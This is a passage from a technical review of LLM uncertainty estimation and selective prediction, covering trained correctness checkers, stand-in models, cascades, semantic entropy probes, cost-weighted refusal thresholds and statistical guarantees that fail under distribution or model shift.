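A checker of this kind needs many wrong answers to learn from, and strong models make few mistakes on popular tests. Hayes and colleagues therefore favoured benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. More than half of the training examples involve images, where the models still make frequent mistakes. When the checker had only 1,000 text examples to learn from, adding the image examples raised its AUROC on text questions from 0.730 to 0.789.

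The trained checker also works on models whose answers were not in its training data. Across 13 such models from eight organizations, the AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the checker was trained. This performance depended on including answers from weaker models in the training data. With answers from only the four strongest models, the average AUROC over 11 unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and then adding those from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814.

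The probabilities transfer less well than the ranking. On four unseen open models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 26%. Fitting a simple correction to 100 labelled answers from each model reduced it to 6–8%. Transfer to new subjects is harder than transfer to new models. Hayes and colleagues report that ranking gets worse when the training data leave out a whole subject area, and that the correction restores calibration but not ranking. In a separate test that left out five benchmarks at a time, the AUROC hardly changed, perhaps because the remaining benchmarks covered similar subjects.

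Even with an AUROC of 0.86, people would have to check many answers themselves. The models in the main comparison were right about half the time. At a threshold where 90% of accepted answers were correct, Pinocchio accepted between 27% and 35% of all answers. It also gave 48 wrong answers a probability of being correct above 0.9. Many of these were plausible but false descriptions of an image, which are hard to detect from the text alone.

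### Small models as stand-ins

When a provider hides the target model's probabilities, another option is to use those of an open model. The simplest version samples the open model and assumes that its uncertainty matches the target's. Hayes and colleagues tried this with five answers per question from an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B. The semantic entropy of those answers detected the closed models' errors with an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. A small model's uncertainty shows mainly that the question is hard for that model. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing the open model's answers with the target's can work better, but in the test by Hayes and colleagues this method reached only 0.466. It counted two answers as agreeing only if their text matched exactly, which is rare for long answers.

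Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, first train the stand-in to imitate the target:

1. They send the target 100 prompts and keep ten answers to each that largely agree in meaning.
2. They fine-tune a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on these answers. A second network tries to tell the stand-in's answers from the target's, and the stand-in learns to make that difficult.
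3. When the target answers a new question, they run the answer through the stand-in and record its logits at each token.
4. They turn the logits into an uncertainty score and average it over the least certain tokens.

The score multiplies a measure of how evenly the top K logits are spread by a measure of how small they are:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

Here α_k is the k-th largest logit, with negative values set to zero. Logits of 20 and 10 give 0.06, while logits of 10 and 0 give 0.17. Softmax would give the same probabilities in both cases. The table compares the stand-in's AUROC with that of the strongest sampling method for GPT-4, and with that of the models' own token probabilities for the two open targets.

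| Target | Score | TruthfulQA | BioASQ (biomedicine) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Number of distinct meanings | 0.661 | 0.639 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4 | Stand-in | 0.808 | 0.699 | 0.689 |
| Llama 2 70B | Own token probabilities | 0.659 | 0.571 | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 70B | Stand-in | 0.802 | 0.705 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3 32B | Own token probabilities | 0.657 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3 32B | Stand-in | 0.748 | 0.657 | 0.694 |

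The small stand-in model beat the target's own probabilities in all six comparisons, so it cannot simply be recovering them. Training it to imitate the target helped only slightly, raising its result for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA from 0.778 to 0.808. Most of the signal therefore comes from how an independent model scores the target's text, rather than from approximating the hidden logits.

Half of the training prompts came from the same kinds of task as the tests, so results on an unrelated task may be lower. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are much weaker than current models. Cui and colleagues do not compare their method with stated confidence, which takes less computation. Stated confidence did better on TriviaQA in the June evaluation, but that evaluation used newer models and a different grader.

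## When is the extra computation worth its cost?

Operators care less about AUROC than about how many wrong answers reach users and how many right ones the system refuses. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. A threshold that catches 70% of the wrong answers and refuses 10% of the right ones blocks 350 wrong answers and 950 right ones. Of the 8,700 accepted answers, 150 (1.7%) are still wrong. Someone who checks the 1,300 refused answers would find 27% of them wrong.

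The remaining error rate also depends on how often the model is wrong before any answers are refused. If 20% of the answers are wrong, and the threshold catches the same share of wrong answers and refuses the same share of correct ones as before, 600 errors remain among 7,800 accepted answers, or 7.7%, even though the detector's AUROC is unchanged.

### Strict thresholds

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Two very different detectors for the original 10,000 answers could both have an AUROC of 0.80. Detector A ranks 400 of the 500 errors below every right answer and the other 100 above every right answer. Detector B ranks 60% of the right answers above every error and mixes the rest randomly with the errors.

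If the operator can tolerate an error rate of 2%, detector A is better, because it lets the operator accept every right answer, while detector B allows only about 6,900 answers in total. If the limit is 0.5%, the operator can still accept about 6,000 answers with B but none with A, because A's 100 top-ranked errors keep the error rate above 1% at every threshold. These are confident errors, which token probabilities and resampling both tend to miss. Operators of safety-critical systems should therefore compare detectors by their coverage at the required error rate.

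### Weighting errors by severity

The 150 remaining errors in the first example may include the most harmful ones, since a confidence score does not measure how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose 10 of the 500 errors are dangerous, such as a wrong drug dose, and each does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. A detector that catches 350 ordinary errors and no dangerous ones catches 70% of the errors but prevents only 23% of the harm.

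*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of 15,000 questions its own cost of error, L. LLM judges compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a mistake would have the most and least serious consequences. A statistical model then estimated L from these choices. On 1,500 of the questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with one based on human judgements, so the costs are reasonable but rough.

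A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points. Refusing a question that has an answer loses C points, because the user must look for help elsewhere. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. The model should answer when this is at least −C, which gives:

$$p \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

With C = 2, the model needs a probability of at least 0.73 when the penalty for an error is 10 points, and 0.97 when it is 100. This rule compares p with a fixed number, so it needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking.

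Half of the questions have no definite answer, and refusing those earns a point. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and refused 62% of the unanswerable ones, while GPT-5 answered 61% correctly and refused 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score was slightly lower, at 0.730 against 0.735 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Only one of four models did better when told to consider the risk of each question before answering than when given a simple hint that it could refuse. It is probably safer for the operator to decide how to weigh wrong answers against refusals than to leave that to the model.

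Sampling added little in this test. On two small open models, ranking answers by token probability raised the score by 0.01 to 0.07 over a plain answer-or-refuse decision. Ranking them by agreement among five samples changed the score by −0.015 to +0.002.

### The price of another caught error

An ensemble of M classifiers takes M passes per input, and semantic entropy with K samples requires generating K extra answers and comparing their meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary generation. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports about 200 to 430 tokens per question for semantic entropy, compared with 16 to 43 for a single short answer.

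In the first example, taking ten samples per question would mean generating 100,000 extra answers. If this raised the share of errors caught from 70% to 80% without more refusals, it would catch 50 more errors, or one for every 2,000 extra answers. At one cent per answer, catching each of those errors would cost $20, which is worth paying for a wrong drug dose but not for a wrong film title. The money is wasted if sampling does not improve the ranking on the task.

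The gain from an ensemble can be small too. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. An ensemble that used its averaged maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the confidence score always came first, but its lead over a single network's MSP was not statistically significant. On tasks with more than two classes, with thresholds set to accept 70% of inputs, the ensemble made 11.7% as many errors as always guessing the most common class would, and the single network made 12.7% as many.

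### Cascades

A cascade saves computation by running further models only on some inputs. In an ordinary cascade, the first model passes on every input it is unsure about. This is wasteful for selective prediction, because the system will refuse the most uncertain inputs anyway. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, pass on only inputs whose confidence is close to the threshold, where a second opinion is most likely to change the decision:

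1. They find the first model's threshold on validation data, for example the one that gives a 5% error rate among accepted images.
2. They draw a window around it that contains the nearest 10% of images on each side.
3. Images outside the window keep the first model's prediction and confidence. Those inside go to a second model, and the cascade averages the two models' probabilities.
4. They set a new threshold for the combined scores.

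The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

| System | Coverage at 5% error | Computation (billions of operations per image) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 | 826 |
| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 8.18 | 439 |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 4.91 | 687 |

The cascade achieved 85% of the ensemble's gain with 20% more computation than one network, whereas the ensemble needed 100% more. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks also had about the same coverage at 5% error as one larger EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30% of the computation. This partly answers Abe and colleagues' argument that a larger single network can replace an ensemble, since the larger network may need more computation.

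Far from the chosen threshold, the cascade behaves like the first network alone, so an operator who changes the threshold must also move the window. Cascades also slow down if unfamiliar inputs fall inside the window more often than familiar ones. Xia and Bouganis fixed this by using the confidence scores of incoming images to recentre the window, which requires no labels. Confident errors are a more serious limitation because they lie above the window, so the second model never processes them.

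The same approach could also reduce the sampling needed for LLMs. In the first example, sampling ten answers only for the 20% of questions nearest the threshold would take 20,000 extra answers. If this kept 85% of the gain, catching each extra error would take about 470 answers instead of 2,000. Xia and Bouganis tested only image classifiers, so these proportions may not hold for LLMs. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) combines refusal with cascades that pass hard questions from small LLMs to larger ones. Because the models' uncertainty is correlated, a small model can often predict that a larger one would refuse too, and the larger model then doesn't have to run.

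### Predicting semantic entropy in one pass

Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes require repeated sampling only during training. For each training question, the researchers save the model's hidden state near the end of one answer. They then sample ten more answers, compute count-only semantic entropy from them, and label the question "high" or "low". They train a linear classifier to predict this label from the hidden state, without needing to know the correct answers. Using the trained probe takes almost no extra computation.

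The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The highest scores may overstate the probes' ability, because one biomedical dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, and a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising them. In a more convincing test, the researchers added a helpful passage to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training had included no such passages.

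On the tasks used for training, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong labels, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and +0.03. On a task left out of training, the semantic entropy probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and may be linked to different features in each task.

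The probes did not match semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and they share its main weakness, missing mistakes that the model repeats across samples. But for open models, whose hidden states are available, they offer a first stage that needs little computation.

### Estimating uncertainty from part of an answer

Zhu and colleagues (May 2026) test whether a detector can judge an LLM's answer before the LLM finishes it. Their method, Logit Magnitude, scores each token based on the size of its largest positive logits. It averages the scores of the few top-scoring tokens and stops generation when no new token has joined them for a set number of steps.

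On news questions, stopping early shortened Qwen3.5-4B's average answer from 15.7 to 11.7 tokens and lowered the AUROC only from 0.751 to 0.750. Semantic entropy reached 0.761. On questions about medical records, Logit Magnitude reached an AUROC of 0.770 with 38 tokens, while semantic entropy reached 0.667 with 430.

Most of the saving comes from using one answer instead of ten. Stopping early saved this model only 12% to 25% of the tokens in an already short answer, and the system still has to generate the rest if it accepts the answer. The saving could be larger for long answers, but Zhu and colleagues did not test those.

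It is also unclear how reliable the score is on other models. Zhu and colleagues treat large logits as a sign of uncertainty, while Cui and colleagues' stand-in method treats small ones that way. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits' size may not mean the same thing in every model. Logit Magnitude failed for Llama 3 on the medical records.

A second method, MetaUE, predicts the Logit Magnitude score from the question alone, using a small network trained on earlier questions. Its AUROC on the news questions was 0.717. A system could use it to send hard questions elsewhere before the LLM writes anything, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

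### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The threshold matters as much as the score. A threshold that gave a 2% error rate on a few hundred labelled answers may have done so by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this with a method that works for any uncertainty score:

1. Choose J candidate thresholds in advance.
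2. Collect a set of answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compute its uncertainty score.
3. For each threshold, calculate the error rate R̂ among the n answers it accepts, then an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, use the one that accepts the most answers. If none qualifies, the target is out of reach.

The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails:

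$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(J/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose J is 20, δ is 0.05, and a threshold accepts 1,000 labelled answers, of which 17 are wrong. The observed error rate is 1.7%, but this bound is 7.2%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about 3.2%. Meeting a strict target takes a lot of labelled data. Even with no errors, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% takes 597 accepted answers.

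Dividing δ among the J thresholds matters because the more thresholds are tried, the more likely it is that one looks good by chance. The proof includes this step, but the paper's algorithm listing omits it and takes its thresholds from the labelled data. Code that follows the listing does not have the proven guarantee.

This guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, holds only on average over all inputs. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on seven two-class datasets in which one class was rare. When accepting 70% of inputs, 11 of the methods refused so many from the rare class that its share of the accepted inputs was less than half its usual share.

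### When the inputs or the model change

The proof assumes that labelled and future answers come from the same source, and that the model and its settings don't change. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) relies on a similar assumption for a guarantee that covers written reasoning as well as answers.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to keep the error rate at or below 10%, with a 5% chance of exceeding it. They set them on science questions that were one-third easy, one-third medium and one-third hard. When they raised the share of hard questions to one half, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%, so the overshoot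 was usually modest. Even when the mix of questions stayed the same, the models exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, perhaps partly because the method chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for that choice.

Asking Qwen to reason step by step did more harm. When Salem and colleagues made this change but kept the same threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7% to 20%. A new threshold brought the rate back to 7%, but the system then answered 36% of the questions instead of 67%. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference.

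Setting a new threshold requires new labelled examples. When Llama was applied to a different set of questions, 25 labelled examples were too few to approve any threshold. With 50, the system could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%.

A guarantee can fail even if the questions and the prompt stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested conformal prediction with a target of 90%, changing only the temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Across eight models on difficult exam questions, the sets of answers it produced included the correct one 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to choose the threshold. When the settings differed, this rate averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%.

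The softmax formula shows how temperature can do this. If there are two options and the correct one has a logit 1 lower than the other, its probability is 0.38 at a temperature of 2 but 0.12 at 0.5. A set that keeps every option above 0.15 therefore includes the correct option at a temperature of 2 but not at 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calculate a threshold for every setting that might be used and adopt the most cautious one.

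Thresholds sometimes transfer well. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one benchmark of long factual answers kept the error rate broadly near its target on another. Thresholds probably transfer better between similar tasks, but an operator cannot know in advance whether the tasks are similar enough. Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare incoming data with the validation data. These tests can detect a change in the inputs before anyone labels new answers.

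In Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark, most methods accepted close to the intended share of familiar inputs. The benchmark also tested the image classifiers on pictures of random noise, all of which they should refuse. No method refused every noise picture on all 20 image datasets. With thresholds meant to accept 99% of familiar images, the best method, an ensemble scored by entropy, accepted 46% of the noise on average, and an ensemble scored by its averaged MSP accepted 70%. On a dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the noise, even at much stricter thresholds.
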